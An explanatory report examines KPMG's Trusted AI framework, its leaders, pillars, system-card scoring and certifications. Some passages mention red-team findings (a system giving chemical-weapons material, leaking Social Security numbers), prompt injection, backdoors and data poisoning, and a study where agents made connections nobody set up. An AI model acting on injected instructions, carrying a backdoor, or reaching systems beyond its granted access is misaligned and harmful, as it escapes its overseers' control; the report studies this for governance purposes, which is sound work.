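# KPMG's Trusted AI leaders and the KPMG Trusted AI framework

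## Who leads Trusted AI at KPMG and what the framework says

KPMG is one of the Big Four, the world's four largest accounting and consulting networks, alongside Deloitte, EY and PwC. Its firms audit companies' accounts, advise on tax and sell consulting. Trusted AI is KPMG's name for its approach to managing artificial intelligence. Its core is a short text that sets out three principles and ten "ethical pillars", which are qualities an AI system should have, such as fairness, security and explainability. KPMG applies the framework to the AI its staff use and also bases client services on it. KPMG (2023) announced the framework in London on 8 December 2023. In the same announcement, it named David Rowlands, until then head of consulting at the UK firm, to the new post of Global Head of AI. KPMG published a revised text in April 2026.

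KPMG is a network of legally separate firms that use the name under licence. More than 276,000 people work for these firms in 138 countries and territories, according to KPMG (2026). Each firm bears its own obligations and liabilities, according to a KPMG press release (2025). KPMG International Limited, a private English company, coordinates the network and provides no services to clients. According to Bloomberg Law's *KPMG's New Global Leader Infuses Firm With AI, Operations Savvy* (2026), Gary Wingrove, the incoming global chief executive, oversaw the merger of dozens of smaller affiliates into regional hubs when he was chief operating officer.

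This structure limits what a global framework can do. A bank in New York that wants advice on its AI hires KPMG LLP, the US firm. KPMG International, which launched the framework, does no work for the bank. The bank benefits from the framework only to the extent that KPMG LLP has built it into its procedures and the terms of the job. The text also makes it hard to tell who has committed to what, because in the April 2026 version, KPMG (2026) defines "we" as the global organisation, KPMG International, one or more member firms, or some combination of these.

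KPMG's member firms sell several kinds of work on AI, and outsiders can rely on some kinds more than others. Consulting advice is for the client's own use and gives no independent verdict on whether the client's AI is sound. Assurance is an independent practitioner's conclusion, based on evidence, about whether something meets stated criteria. Attestation is the US accounting profession's term for assurance that a practitioner gives in a formal report under the profession's standards. Certification is a certification body's statement that an organisation or product meets a standard, within a defined scope. KPMG's client page, *Building trust into AI and AI agents from day one*, offers "AI assurance" alongside strategy, policy-writing and help with regulation, and describes it as testing, examining evidence and reporting on a client's controls and claims. A firm that has designed a client's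 controls is badly placed to give an independent conclusion about them, and KPMG adds a notice to the framework that it may not be allowed to provide some of its services to companies it audits.

### The three leaders

Three people have "Trusted AI Leader" in their titles. Two are global leaders and two are US leaders, so the titles alone do not show who is responsible for what.

Bryan McGowan has the client-facing role. He is a principal at KPMG LLP, a rank equivalent to partner, and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives his title as Global and US Trusted AI Leader. An older KPMG biography, *Bryan McGowan*, describes him as leading US Trusted AI "for Consulting" and running "go-to-market efforts", meaning sales, for the firm's risk business. The services page lists him as the contact for prospective clients. KPMG's *Building trust and accountability in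 AI systems* covers the US firm's work writing system cards (reports that describe and score a whole AI system) for a client, and lists him among the team.

Samantha Gloede works at KPMG International, in a role that covers the whole network. In May 2025, Tech Brew's *Workers are using AI faster than their employers can make rules* (2025) called her "trusted enterprise leader". That November she took on a second post as Global Head of Risk Services, according to UNLEASH's *You can't be successful with AI if you don't have the right* (2025), and by 31 December KPMG listed her as Global Head of Risk Services and Global Trusted AI Leader. She is responsible for the risk services that member firms offer, including Trusted AI. She told UNLEASH that her first priority was working out how to apply AI to those services.

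Aisha Tahirkheli looks after the US firm's own use of AI. She described the job in November 2024 in the Responsible AI Institute's *Leaders in Responsible AI* (2024), a series of interviews with the institute's members. As "the Trusted AI leader for our firm", she chairs the Trusted AI Council, a committee that reviews the framework and turns it into policies, processes, technology and training. In the full interview, the Responsible AI Institute's *Aisha Tahirkheli*, she said Trusted AI training was mandatory for the firm's more than 40,000 professionals. She was a managing director then; by December 2025 KPMG called her Principal and US Trusted AI Leader. Her role partly overlaps with McGowan's, since KPMG lists both as contacts for clients in the 2025 survey summary. Another executive also speaks for the firm's internal controls. When KPMG LLP announced a certificate for one of its own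 AI agents in August 2026, it quoted Arun Rajappa, its head of risk management and compliance, on governing its own technology.

A reorganisation in autumn 2026 changed the structure around these posts. Steve Chase had been responsible for the US firm's responsible-use principles and policy since 2023, according to KPMG's *Steve Chase to Serve as Vice Chair*, and The Conference Board's *Aisha Tahirkheli* lists Tahirkheli in his AI and Digital Innovation group. Chase was due to retire on 30 September 2026. The next day a new unit, Client Technology & Innovation, took over under Todd Lohr, who reports directly to the US chief executive, Tim Walsh. *KPMG reorgs AI division to create new incubator* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the unit's four tasks: the products KPMG sells, new commercial terms for selling them, firmwide AI and data strategy, and an in-house incubator for new companies. *KPMG creates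 new division to accelerate AI-native ventures* (Umesh, 2026) also describes a unit for building businesses quickly.

Trusted AI is not one of the four tasks, and neither journalist mentions a change to the three leaders' titles. KPMG's *Accelerate the value of AI and agents with confidence*, an undated page currently on the network's site, uses the April 2026 wording of the pillars and still lists Gloede and McGowan under the titles above. The latest dated source for Tahirkheli's title is from December 2025. It is unclear whether Lohr took over responsible-use policy along with AI strategy. If he did, the people who write the US firm's AI rules now work for the executive responsible for launching AI businesses quickly.

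### McGowan's background and views

McGowan came to AI from technology risk, the branch of consulting that deals with whether a company's computer systems do what they should and who can tamper with them. His older KPMG biography describes more than 20 years of large projects. For much of the last decade he helped clients automate work, first with software robots that repeat clerical steps and then with early machine-learning models. He also helped develop KPMG products for identifying and measuring risks. According to *Bryan McGowan*, his biography on the National Association of Corporate Directors site, he and his team led the global design of the Trusted AI framework and developed the services that go with it.

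McGowan therefore has a commercial interest in his main public argument, that companies adopt AI faster than they learn to govern it. In May 2025 KPMG launched KPMG AI Trust, a suite of client services that applies the framework. "AI is moving fast, but governance is lagging," McGowan said in the announcement, which appears in Inside Public Accounting's *KPMG Launches AI Trust Services* (2025). Gloede made much the same point that month in a report that Tech Brew covered. In KPMG's *Trust in AI 2025* (2025), McGowan added that employees were asking for more training and clearer policies.

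McGowan gave his most detailed account of the problem in an interview on *Bottleneck to Breakthrough* (2026), a podcast from the governance-software company OneTrust. A large technology company, which he did not name, had written an AI policy based on recognised standards but could not keep up with it. Each review took 30 to 45 days because staff gathered the documents and checked the safeguards by hand for every system, regardless of risk. A couple of hundred systems were waiting. McGowan's illustrative figures were 5 to 10 reviews a month against a backlog growing by 20 to 30. At 10 a month, 200 systems would take 20 months to clear even if no new ones arrived.

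The remedy was to sort systems by risk. McGowan described intake questions about the type of system, its underlying technology, any proprietary data it connects to and the regulations that apply. Software rules use the answers to assign a rating, such as low, moderate, high or unacceptable, and to determine which parts of the framework and which controls apply. Low-risk tools need fewer approvals. The client also automated some information-gathering. McGowan said review times fell to two weeks or less in most cases, but gave no figures on whether the faster process missed anything.

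That omission matters because the rating depends on what people enter in the form, and McGowan's own remarks about testing are a reason to distrust such forms. He told the podcast that much of the governance paperwork he sees consists of somebody's statement that a safeguard is in place or that a test took place. He said the findings were "eye-opening" when his team tested the systems themselves. A financial services client had to open support tickets with its technology suppliers because safeguards did not work as intended. He names neither the client nor the products, so outsiders cannot check the story, but it runs against the interest of anyone selling governance by questionnaire, including KPMG, although it also helps to sell testing.

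McGowan is concerned that human review of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence, comes too late. If one agent calls on four or five others before a person sees any output, checking the final document is not enough. The reviewer also needs a log that nobody can alter, to see which steps the agents took and whether their sources were acceptable. Access is a related problem. An AI tool that a person operates can inherit that person's permissions, so it has access only to the files that person may see. An agent that acts by itself needs its own digital identity, and somebody must decide what happens if it tries to create another identity or connect to another system. In a study by KPMG and the University of Amsterdam on whether a company could run with no employees, he said, agents began to make connections that nobody had set up.

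In a 2025 email to CIO Dive, a trade publication, he had listed the controls he favours for this. They include unalterable logs, visibility of the agent's reasoning, fail-safes and "zero trust", under which a system checks every access request instead of trusting anything already inside the network. He takes an information-security approach, treating the agent as a new kind of user that should be restricted and have its actions recorded.

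### The principles and the ten pillars

The framework's three principles are broad statements of intent. *Values-driven* means that KPMG's corporate values guide its use of AI. *Human-centric* means that KPMG prioritizes the effect on people and uses AI to extend what they can do. These two hardly changed between versions, but KPMG rewrote the third, *trustworthy*. KPMG (2023) explained it mostly in terms of data, saying the network would strive to acquire and use data ethically and to comply with privacy law and confidentiality requirements. The 2026 text adds the ethical impact of systems, their technical robustness and openness about how they operate, but no longer mentions confidentiality.

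The pillars are more specific, and KPMG reworded all ten.

| Pillar | December 2023 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Design systems to "reduce or eliminate bias" against individuals, communities and groups | Manage systems to "mitigate bias" and promote inclusive engagement for all people |
| Transparency | Disclose enough to give stakeholders "a clear understanding of what is happening" in each system | Make "reasonable disclosures" that people are dealing with AI, that AI generated some content or that it influenced a decision |
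| Explainability | Build systems in a way that answers how and why they reached a conclusion | Give an understandable explanation of outputs, actions or decisions, suited to the use case, context and audience |
| Accountability | Embed human oversight and responsibility, to manage risk and comply with the law | Apply "appropriate levels of human oversight" and uphold professional responsibility and quality |
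| Data ("Data integrity" in 2023) | Acquire data lawfully; assess its accuracy, completeness, appropriateness and quality | Acquire and handle data in line with law and contracts; assess its accuracy, integrity, completeness, relevance and quality |
| Reliability | Operate consistently within the intended purpose and scope, at the desired precision | Perform consistently within the intended scope, at the desired precision |
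| Security | Use "robust and resilient practices" against bad actors, misinformation or adverse events | Manage systems so as to guard against the same threats |
| Safety | Design and implement systems to guard against harm to people, businesses and property | Manage systems to guard against those harms and harm to societal well-being |
| Privacy | Design systems to comply with privacy and data protection law | Manage systems to comply with that law throughout their life |
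| Sustainability | Design systems to be energy efficient, cut carbon emissions and support a cleaner environment | Use AI where its purpose warrants it; optimise energy efficiency and minimise emissions |

The same change appears in several rows. In 2023 KPMG tied fairness, safety and privacy to how a system is designed. In 2026 it asks firms to manage systems for these qualities "across the AI lifecycle", from strategy and data through modelling and evaluation to deployment and monitoring. The wider pillars now cover a company that buys a model and can't influence its design but can manage how the model is used. They also cover a recruitment tool that is fair at launch but could become unfair when the applicants change.

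Other changes make a pillar easier to meet, most clearly in the case of transparency. If a bank used AI to help decide on loans, the 2023 wording meant that the applicant, as a stakeholder, should have had a clear understanding of what was happening in the system. Under the 2026 wording, the bank only has to tell the applicant that AI influenced the decision. Explaining the decision now falls to the explainability pillar alone, which KPMG also relaxed, because a short explanation for a customer may be "appropriate" where an engineer or a regulator would need far more. There is a sensible case for this, since a complete technical account would be useless to most borrowers. The new text does ask for an explanation that people can understand and that covers a system's actions as well as its conclusions, which suits agents. Accountability also became more flexible, with "appropriate levels" of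 oversight, and it lost its reference to legal compliance.

The fairness requirement in the 2026 text is close to the one in the 2023 text. The 2023 text called for KPMG to "reduce or eliminate" bias, which a system could satisfy by only reducing it, and the 2026 text calls for mitigating bias, which also means reducing it. However, KPMG no longer states the ambition to eliminate bias, and it dropped the 2023 text's opening commitment to deploy AI in a way that is "free from bias".

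Transparency is now weaker but much easier to test. An inspector can open a chatbot and see whether it identifies itself as AI, or check whether a loan letter mentions AI's part in the decision. Testing for "a clear understanding" would require asking recipients what they had understood. Part of the data pillar can now be checked too, because a reviewer can compare the use of a dataset with the contract under which the firm obtained it. Explainability has become harder to test, unless somebody decides beforehand who the audience is and what it needs to know.

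KPMG broadened its definitions of safety and sustainability in ways that are hard to measure. It does not define "societal well-being", and two reviewers could easily disagree about whether a system that replaces a call centre harms it. Under sustainability, KPMG now says that a system's purpose should warrant its use. This goes further than anything in the 2023 version, because a firm could conclude that it should not use AI for a task at all. But KPMG does not explain how to weigh a system's purpose against the energy it uses.

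The Trusted AI council is in charge of the text. KPMG describes it in both versions as a global, cross-functional group. The council established the principles, reviews them as regulation and technology change, and guides how member firms apply them, including through training. KPMG does not name the council's members in either version or mention any power to stop a system. Tahirkheli described the council she chairs in very similar terms, but she was speaking as the leader for the US firm, so it is unclear whether she meant the global council or an American one.

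Neither version contains a threshold, a test or a penalty. Every pillar is a sentence about what "should" happen. The reliability pillar, for instance, calls for "the desired state of precision" but gives no figure and doesn't specify who sets the desired level. A document-reading tool that gets one page in five wrong could therefore satisfy it if the tool's owner had set the target at 80 per cent.

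## How KPMG turns the principles into controls and scores

The pillars don't specify thresholds or tests, so whoever applies them has to set these. KPMG's member firms supply some of them to clients through the KPMG AI Trust suite. The suite runs on ServiceNow's AI Control Tower, software that companies use to record, approve and monitor their AI in one place. According to KPMG (2025), clients get a standard inventory, monitoring of key risk indicators, a system card for every AI system, and a workspace shared by risk, IT, legal and business staff. KPMG also offers the same method on OneTrust's software.

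Control Tower began in 2025 as a way to monitor AI inside ServiceNow's own platform, a narrower reach than this list suggests (Techzine, 2026). In May 2026 ServiceNow was extending it to systems that other companies host and adding a "kill switch" to shut down AI processes, which Techzine considered technically very challenging. KPMG has a financial interest in the product. That same month, KPMG (2026) announced an expanded alliance with ServiceNow that includes US$40 million in services over three years and ServiceNow funding for joint marketing. KPMG LLP also has some experience with Control Tower because it uses the product to manage its own AI.

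### From the intake form to launch

*Hidden Trust Boundaries in Agentic AI*, a conference presentation by Roosa, Medeiros and Boswell (2026), contains KPMG's most detailed public account of the workflow. Katie Boswell is a managing director at KPMG, and the other two speakers are lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright. KPMG's slides use the example of a writing tool that scans text as staff type it, enforces the company's brand standards and suggests keywords.

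The process starts with an intake form much like the one McGowan described, but this one also covers who makes the tool and how it encrypts and disposes of data. KPMG also suggests scanning the company's network for unreported AI. A questionnaire then measures the tool's inherent risk, the risk before any safeguards, and the result determines which controls apply. Once the controls are in place, the company assesses them and records the remaining, or residual, risk. Each system gets a rating of critical, high, moderate or low.

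Low-risk systems are exempt from KPMG's testing and do not need a system card. A wrong answer on the intake form could therefore put the writing tool in the low tier, where it would skip the testing that might reveal the mistake. KPMG recommends two controls that help a little. A governance committee regularly reviews how tiers are assigned, though not the answers on the forms, and the company reassesses each system's risk periodically or after a significant event.

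A steering committee drawn from legal, security, procurement and other departments can stop the project. If it approves, developers run the usual software tests, and then a red team, which attacks the system to find its weaknesses, works through KPMG's 161 tests. KPMG groups these tests under 32 "measurable attributes", which it spreads unevenly across the pillars. Security has nine, safety has two, and fairness has one, "solution bias", which has to cover race, religion, sex, age, disability and several other characteristics.

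The slides include sample findings from such tests. In one, a system produced rude content and material on chemical weapons. In another, a system revealed Social Security numbers along with people's full names. In a third, the testers got a system to recommend North Korea as a destination because of its black markets. KPMG tells clients to log such findings and fix them by deadlines the clients set themselves. The results go into the system card and its score, and the company then has another chance to reject the system. The system enters the "Trusted AI inventory" and goes into use only after that. KPMG's paper on system cards puts the inventory much earlier, as something the card depends on. That order makes more sense if the company also wants a record of the systems it is still assessing or has rejected.

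### A risk and its control

KPMG publishes a free catalogue of controls, *Deploying trustworthy AI*, with a foreword by McGowan. Under each pillar, it lists risks and suggested controls for them. KPMG calls the controls illustrative and warns that the list is incomplete and that not every company will need all of them. The edition with a 2026 copyright date still uses the 2023 wording of the pillars.

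One risk under accountability is that a system's performance declines over time and nobody notices its errors or acts on them. The suggested control is to assess the system's outputs periodically against its original business and ethical requirements. Under KPMG's procedure for this control, the system's owner compares a sample of outputs with set indicators of performance and risk every quarter. The company investigates and resolves any variance above its thresholds within five business days, and withdraws the system immediately if there is a major discrepancy.

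This is much more specific than the pillar, which requires only appropriate human oversight. An auditor could ask for the four quarterly reviews and check the dates on the fixes. The company still decides how many outputs to sample, where to set the thresholds and what counts as "major". The reviewer is also the system's owner and may be reluctant to withdraw it.

KPMG works out only five controls in this much detail, covering four of the ten pillars, and two of the five are weak. The fairness example is an annual training course on fairness and accessibility with a pass mark of 85 per cent. A company could meet it without measuring whether its AI is biased, although elsewhere in the catalogue KPMG recommends bias assessments before and after launch. One of the transparency controls is meant to let users opt out of data collection for personalisation and recommendations. In KPMG's example,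 however, a window blocks access until the user clicks to consent, so the only way to opt out is not to use the system.

### What goes into a system card

A system card sets out an AI system's purpose, data, components and limitations, and gives the system a "trust score". McGowan and Tahirkheli explain system cards in KPMG's *When trust in AI matters, system cards keep score*, written with colleagues Leigh Harton and Caleb Hargesheimer. They distinguish a system card from a model card, which covers a single machine-learning model. A chatbot may combine several models with a company's documents, filters and access rules, and any of these can cause it to fail.

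The card requires a set of responsible-AI principles, for which KPMG offers its pillars. It also requires an inventory of the company's AI systems sorted by risk tier, and a defined list of risks, controls and measurable attributes. KPMG says companies can develop all three while they build the card.

Evidence for each attribute comes from either a test or an "attestation", which here means a statement by the system's owner, not an attestation in the accounting sense. KPMG uses these statements to supplement the tests. The card labels each attribute with its type of evidence, but KPMG's description of the evaluation as a "series of independent assessments" is still too generous where the evidence is the owner's statement.

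Scores run from 0 to 100. The printed legend labels 81 to 100 "very high", 71 to 80 "high", 51 to 70 "medium", 41 to 50 "low" and 0 to 40 "N/A". KPMG also uses "N/A" for a pillar that it could not test, so a pillar that scored 15 would carry the same label as an untested one.

### The ExampleChat sample

KPMG illustrates the card with a made-up system called ExampleChat. Its total trust score is 88, or "very high".

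| Pillar | Score | Band | Problem that KPMG notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 100 | Very high | |
| Explainability | 100 | Very high | |
| Transparency | 100 | Very high | |
| Security | 98 | Very high | No way to test for backdoors |
| Privacy | 97 | Very high | |
| Accountability | 95 | Very high | |
| Safety | 75 | High | No automated fail-safe, only manual procedures |
| Reliability | 75 | High | Occasional hallucinations |
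| Sustainability | 50 | Low | Energy efficiency not a priority; no notice to users about energy use |
| Data integrity | N/A | Not scored | No access to the data behind third-party models |

KPMG gives no formula for the total, but 88 is consistent with a plain average that leaves out data integrity, the untested pillar. The other nine scores add up to 790, and 790 divided by 9 is 87.8. Some set of unequal weights could also produce 88. If KPMG counted data integrity as zero, the total would be 790 divided by 10, or 79, and ExampleChat would drop from "very high" to "high".

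Neither treatment is obviously right. Scoring the pillar zero would penalize a company for its supplier's secrecy as if the data were known to be bad, while leaving the pillar out means the company's score doesn't suffer from not knowing. The problem will be common, since any client that builds on a supplier's model without seeing its training data will face it.

The security score of 98 is harder to explain. KPMG rates eight of the nine security attributes "very high" based on tests. The ninth, backdoor detection, looks for hidden behaviour that somebody has planted in a model and can set off later. KPMG rates this "low" for the models from all three suppliers on the card, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and notes that it could not test for backdoors and that no mechanisms were in place. Even if the other eight attributes scored 100 and backdoor detection scored 50, the top of the "low" band,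 an equal-weight average would be 94.4. For the score to reach 98, backdoor detection could count for at most 4 per cent of it, compared with 11 per cent under equal weighting. KPMG may give it a small weight, discount attributes that rest on attestation, or use some other rule. The figures may also be only illustrative, since the card is a sample.

The two gaps are related because poisoned training data is one way to plant a backdoor, and KPMG's slides list data poisoning as an attribute of data integrity. In their presentation, Roosa and colleagues quote a finding that 250 poisoned documents can compromise models of every size studied. A backdoor in ExampleChat could therefore escape both checks most likely to catch it, one of which does not count towards the total while the other barely affects it.

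### The case for and against one number

The total can also hide a known weakness. With a plain average, ExampleChat's security score could fall from 98 to 37 and the total would be 81, which is still "very high". The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices such as country rankings, explains that a surplus in one dimension of an average offsets a deficit in another. The OECD recommends other methods where this is unacceptable, and tells index builders to document and explain their weighting.

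Averaging the pillars equally also gives individual attributes very different weights. Fairness has one attribute, which would count as much towards the total as all nine security attributes together. A client that cares most about security would want to know this before comparing two systems by their totals.

Other designs avoid some of this. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents, caps the total at 30 if security or either of two other critical scores is below 30. If ExampleChat scored 29 on security, its plain average would still be 80, but a cap like this would reduce its total to 30. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) gives no total, on the grounds that users should look at all eight of its dimensions together. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) accepts totals as a summary of broad performance but warns that a good total can hide a failure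 that matters to a particular group of users.

KPMG could also keep the average and publish how it works. Collibra, a data-governance software company, does this for a competing product in Collibra's *AI trust score*. Its score is a weighted average, and the company specifies how it handles missing information. A use case with no risk rating gets zero for that factor, while an agent with no monitoring data from the past week has the monitoring factor left out. Customers can recalculate the score, though it is probably a poorer guide to how an AI system behaves than 161 tests would be, because much of it depends on whether records exist. KPMG describes its card as patent-pending, and its Australian firm reissued the paper in June 2026 with the same sample and still no formula.

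KPMG argues for the card mainly on the grounds that engineers, compliance staff and ordinary users all need to know something about a system, and few of them will read a stack of test reports. It wants one authoritative record that both novices and experts can follow, with a total for quick orientation and the pillar scores and notes beside it. The ExampleChat card supports this argument reasonably well, since every weakness in the table above comes from KPMG's own notes and a reader can find them all in two minutes. The danger is that someone will quote the total without the rest of the card, for example in a board paper or a sales pitch.

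KPMG also expects managers to compare scores with "acceptable thresholds" when they decide whether to launch a system, but it does not suggest any. A client could set a minimum for each pillar so that strong scores on some pillars could not make up for a dangerous score on another. KPMG's *Deploying trusted and ethical AI at an enterprise level* (2025) extends the card to AI agents by adding a trace of their actions and decisions. The trace would give reviewers a record that a score cannot replace, similar to the log that McGowan wants for chains of agents.

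KPMG says the chief executive of one client, an unnamed global asset and wealth manager, requires every high-risk AI system to go through KPMG's testing before launch. KPMG developed a numerical rubric for the results and automated some of the tests. It says the cards have made risk assessments faster and more effective, but gives no figures and does not say whether any system has failed the tests.

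## What KPMG assures for clients and what others have certified about KPMG

KPMG writes a system card mainly for the client, so a regulator or customer who wants an independent conclusion needs formal assurance. On 25 September 2025, KPMG LLP announced a group of services called "AI assurance". Bramwell (2025), in *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*, lists four, only one of which includes a formal, independent conclusion.

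In the first service, KPMG assesses a model's risks, reviews whether the controls on it work, and tests it with statistical methods. The second, model validation, checks a model's accuracy, assumptions and compliance with regulation. For a bank's credit model, that could mean comparing predicted defaults with actual ones. The third examines new systems and updates for changes that affect controls over financial reporting. If a company lets AI match invoices to payments, it may lose a check that a clerk used to perform. KPMG does not attach a formal opinion to any of the three services.

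The fourth, "AI assurance and attestation", offers formal, independent assurance over AI systems against defined standards. KPMG names four sets of criteria. SOC reports are accountants' reports on a service provider's controls, and FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services. SWIFT, the interbank messaging network, has security rules for the banks that use it, and HITRUST is an information-security framework that began in health care. These mostly concern security and data handling, so a chatbot could run on a system with a clean SOC report and still give a customer a made-up answer.

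KPMG says it also uses other standards, but it does not list its own pillars among the criteria. That makes sense, because criteria need to be specific enough for two practitioners to reach similar conclusions, and the pillars are not. KPMG's *What does it mean to “assure AI” in finance?* (2026) describes a broader kind of assurance that would cover the data going into an AI system, the model's performance and the controls around it. It presents this as work that "the auditor of the future" will need to do.

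Elsewhere in the network, KPMG's Australian firm uses "assurance" more loosely. Its page on AI assurance, *Helping organisations build confidence in AI*, includes strategy, business cases, installing security tools and training staff. Some of the services help clients use AI in their own assurance work, which is different from assuring AI. *Trusted AI ISO Certification* (2026), from the same firm, offers "ethical assurance" that a client's use of AI is sound and that the market perceives it as trustworthy. It gives no criteria for either, and checking the second would require an opinion survey.

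KPMG's Singapore firm introduced a Trusted AI Assurance framework in May 2026, when it opened a centre for AI governance with support from the government's Economic Development Board. TechNode Global describes the framework as an assessment of a company's AI governance, compliance, reliability and security, which KPMG adapts to the client's industry. KPMG says the framework complies with the EU's AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and American and Singaporean guidance. The assessment could help an exporter check whether it is ready for European rules. But TechNode Global does not mention a formal opinion at the end, and assessments that vary by client are harder to compare.

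### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 sets common requirements for how companies manage AI. A company must assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI and the AI's effects on people and society, monitor its systems and keep improving how it manages them. According to KPMG Switzerland's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2025), the company must also document every AI risk it identifies and link each one to a control objective. It records the risks and their control objectives in a Statement of Applicability, which the certifier examines.

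Before the audit, the company decides which AI systems, offices and business units the certificate will cover. In the first stage, the certifier checks the company's documents against the standard. In the second, it interviews staff, checks that controls work in the company's technical systems, and looks at the results of internal audits. The company must show evidence that it has corrected any failings. The certificate lasts three years, with annual surveillance audits in between and a new certification audit in the third year.

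If an insurer used a chatbot to answer questions about claims, the certifier would ask who is responsible for the chatbot, whether the insurer assessed its risks, and whether anyone tracks its mistakes. The standard doesn't set a maximum error rate, so an insurer that accepted one wrong answer in 20 could pass if it had assessed that risk and managed it as its own rules require. If the chatbot were outside the certification's scope, the certifier wouldn't need to examine it. KPMG Canada accurately says that certification can validate that a management system operates "within its defined scope".

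This is still worth having, because a competent certifier asks for proof, which McGowan finds missing from much governance paperwork.

KPMG also sells help with getting the certificate. The Australian firm offers "end-to-end support", which includes finding gaps, drafting policies and testing controls. KPMG Canada will help a client fix the gaps, conduct its internal audits and "facilitate" the certification. One firm could thus help write a client's controls and then carry out the internal audit of them, and the outside certifier would see the results as part of its evidence. KPMG Switzerland is an accredited certification body and issues ISO/IEC 42001 certificates itself.

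The Swiss paper also says that KPMG interprets model test results in the light of the Trusted AI framework, but its list of ten qualities differs from the global one. It replaces fairness, reliability, safety and data integrity with "ethical alignment", "technical robustness", "human oversight" and "inclusiveness". Some of these overlap with the pillars they replace, but KPMG could still assess clients in Zurich and New York against different lists under the same name.

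### KPMG's own certificates

Outside bodies have certified several parts of KPMG's network. The details below come from announcements by BSI (2024), the British standards body; KPMG (2025) in the US; KPMG International; KPMG Canada; and the certification company SGS, in *KPMG in India receives ISO 42001 Certification for Artificial Intelligence Management* (2025).

| Part of KPMG | Date | Certifier | Scope announced | Claim to be first |
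|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG Australia | October 2024 | BSI | No boundary given | "First organization in the world to achieve certification by BSI" to the standard |
| KPMG LLP (US) | November 2025 | Schellman | None given | "Among first of the Big Four in the U.S." |
| KPMG International | December 2025 | Schellman | None given | "First of the Big Four's international entities" |
| KPMG in India | December 2025 | SGS | Gurugram and Noida offices | None |
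| KPMG Canada | August 2026 | Schellman | None given | "Among the first professional services firms in Canada" |

KPMG International also lists its Spanish firm as certified.

Only SGS clearly states what its certificate covers, which is two of the 19 Indian cities where KPMG has offices. KPMG International lists India among its certified member firms without mentioning this limit. The other certificates must also have a scope, because the standard requires one, and a client could ask to see it. Without seeing that scope, outsiders can't tell whether the US certificate covers the AI that auditors use, the AI that consultants build for clients, or both.

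KPMG broadened the claim about its Australian firm when repeating it. BSI said only that KPMG Australia was the first organisation BSI had certified to ISO 42001, so another certifier may already have certified someone else. When it launched Workbench, its platform for AI agents, in June 2025, KPMG (2025) wrote that "KPMG is the first organization in the world" to achieve "BSI/ISO 42001" certification. A reader could easily take this to mean that the whole network was certified, or that nobody anywhere had met the standard before. In its March 2026 brochure, the Australian firm claims instead to have been the first organisation in Australia to achieve the certification.

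KPMG International's announcement contains a more serious slip. It says the certificate lets member firms use tools such as Workbench and aIQ Chat "knowing they meet internationally recognized standards", but the standard applies to how an organisation manages AI. A member firm still has to test aIQ Chat to find out whether its answers are accurate.

### AIUC-1 and the testing of one agent

KPMG LLP did put one of its tools, aIQ Capture, through such testing in 2026. The tool is an AI agent that interviews KPMG's professionals by voice and turns their expertise into material that colleagues can use in client work. On 27 August, KPMG and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced that the agent had met AIUC-1, AIUC's private standard for AI agents. The more than 900 technical tests included checks for hallucinations and unsafe content, as well as attempts at prompt injection,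 in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

Tahirkheli told CFO Dive, a trade publication for finance executives, that the tests had found no critical or major vulnerabilities. She also said the certificate "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks", and that confidence would depend on continued monitoring, testing and human accountability. KPMG describes its ISO certificates less carefully. The announcement's headline accurately calls KPMG the first Big Four firm with an AIUC-1 certified "AI capability", but the text below it shortens this to "first of the Big Four to achieve AIUC-1 certification", which sounds as if the firm itself had been certified.

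For a user of aIQ Capture, this certificate is better evidence than the ISO one, because somebody tried to make the agent fail. It would be more useful if KPMG had published how many of the 900 tests the agent failed at first, what the lesser problems were and whether it fixed them. The certificate also isn't evidence about KPMG's other agents. Tahirkheli doesn't think every agent needs a certificate, and says the amount of testing should depend on an agent's purpose, authority, access and possible impact. By that measure aIQ Capture is an odd place to start, since an agent that interviews colleagues could probably do less harm than one that changes a client's financial records.

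KPMG and AIUC also have a growing business relationship. KPMG is joining the consortium of more than 250 security leaders who help shape the AIUC-1 standard. AIUC sells certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents, and its co-founder Rajiv Dattani said that certifying KPMG's agent made possible "a broader assurance relationship". Sensiba, which audits companies against AIUC-1, says applicants work with an accredited auditor throughout the process, but KPMG did not name the auditor for aIQ Capture in its announcement.

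### Cheating in KPMG Australia's exams

Less than a year after KPMG Australia was certified, a new kind of misconduct case began to appear among its staff. In July 2025, a partner took a mandatory course on AI that advised participants to download a reference manual. The partner broke the firm's rules by uploading the manual to an AI tool to answer an exam question. KPMG's monitoring caught this in August, according to International Accounting Bulletin's *KPMG Australia penalises partner*. KPMG fined the partner, who is also a registered company auditor, about A$10,000, to be taken from future income, and made the partner retake the test.

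By February 2026, KPMG Australia had found 28 cases since July of staff using AI in internal exams. One involved a partner, who was fined, and the other 27 involved managers or more junior staff. Andrew Yates, then the firm's chief executive, said, "It's a very hard thing to get on top of" (The Irish Times, *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test*, 2026).

The cases don't prove that BSI was wrong to certify the firm. A management system is supposed to detect breaches and respond to them, and KPMG's did so within about a month in the partner's case. Accounting Times' *KPMG partner uses AI to cheat on AI test, faces fine* (2026) reports that KPMG then upgraded its detection tools. KPMG also promised to disclose the number of cases with its annual results. It caught 28 people, which is not a large number for a firm that employs about 10,000 (HCAMag, *KPMG partner fined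 over AI exam breach*), but no outsider knows how many it missed.

The exams matter because KPMG treats training, such as the annual fairness course in its catalogue, as a control in its own right. If staff can get AI to answer the questions, a high pass rate no longer shows that they understand the rules. An auditor who checks only that everyone completed the course would miss this. BSI said its audit had looked at how KPMG Australia embedded Trusted AI "in the way that KPMG Australia's people work", so the problem is at least close to what it examined. The first annual surveillance audit would have been due around October 2025, two months after KPMG caught the partner. That would have been a good time to ask about the exams, but whether BSI did is not public.

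AI may not be the root of the problem, either. Ho's *U.S. Audit Regulator Disciplines KPMG Australia for Cheating by its Auditors* reports that the US audit regulator fined KPMG Australia US$450,000 in 2021 after its auditors cheated on internal tests. Some staff apparently saw mandatory tests as a formality before they had AI to help with them, and better AI controls won't change that attitude.

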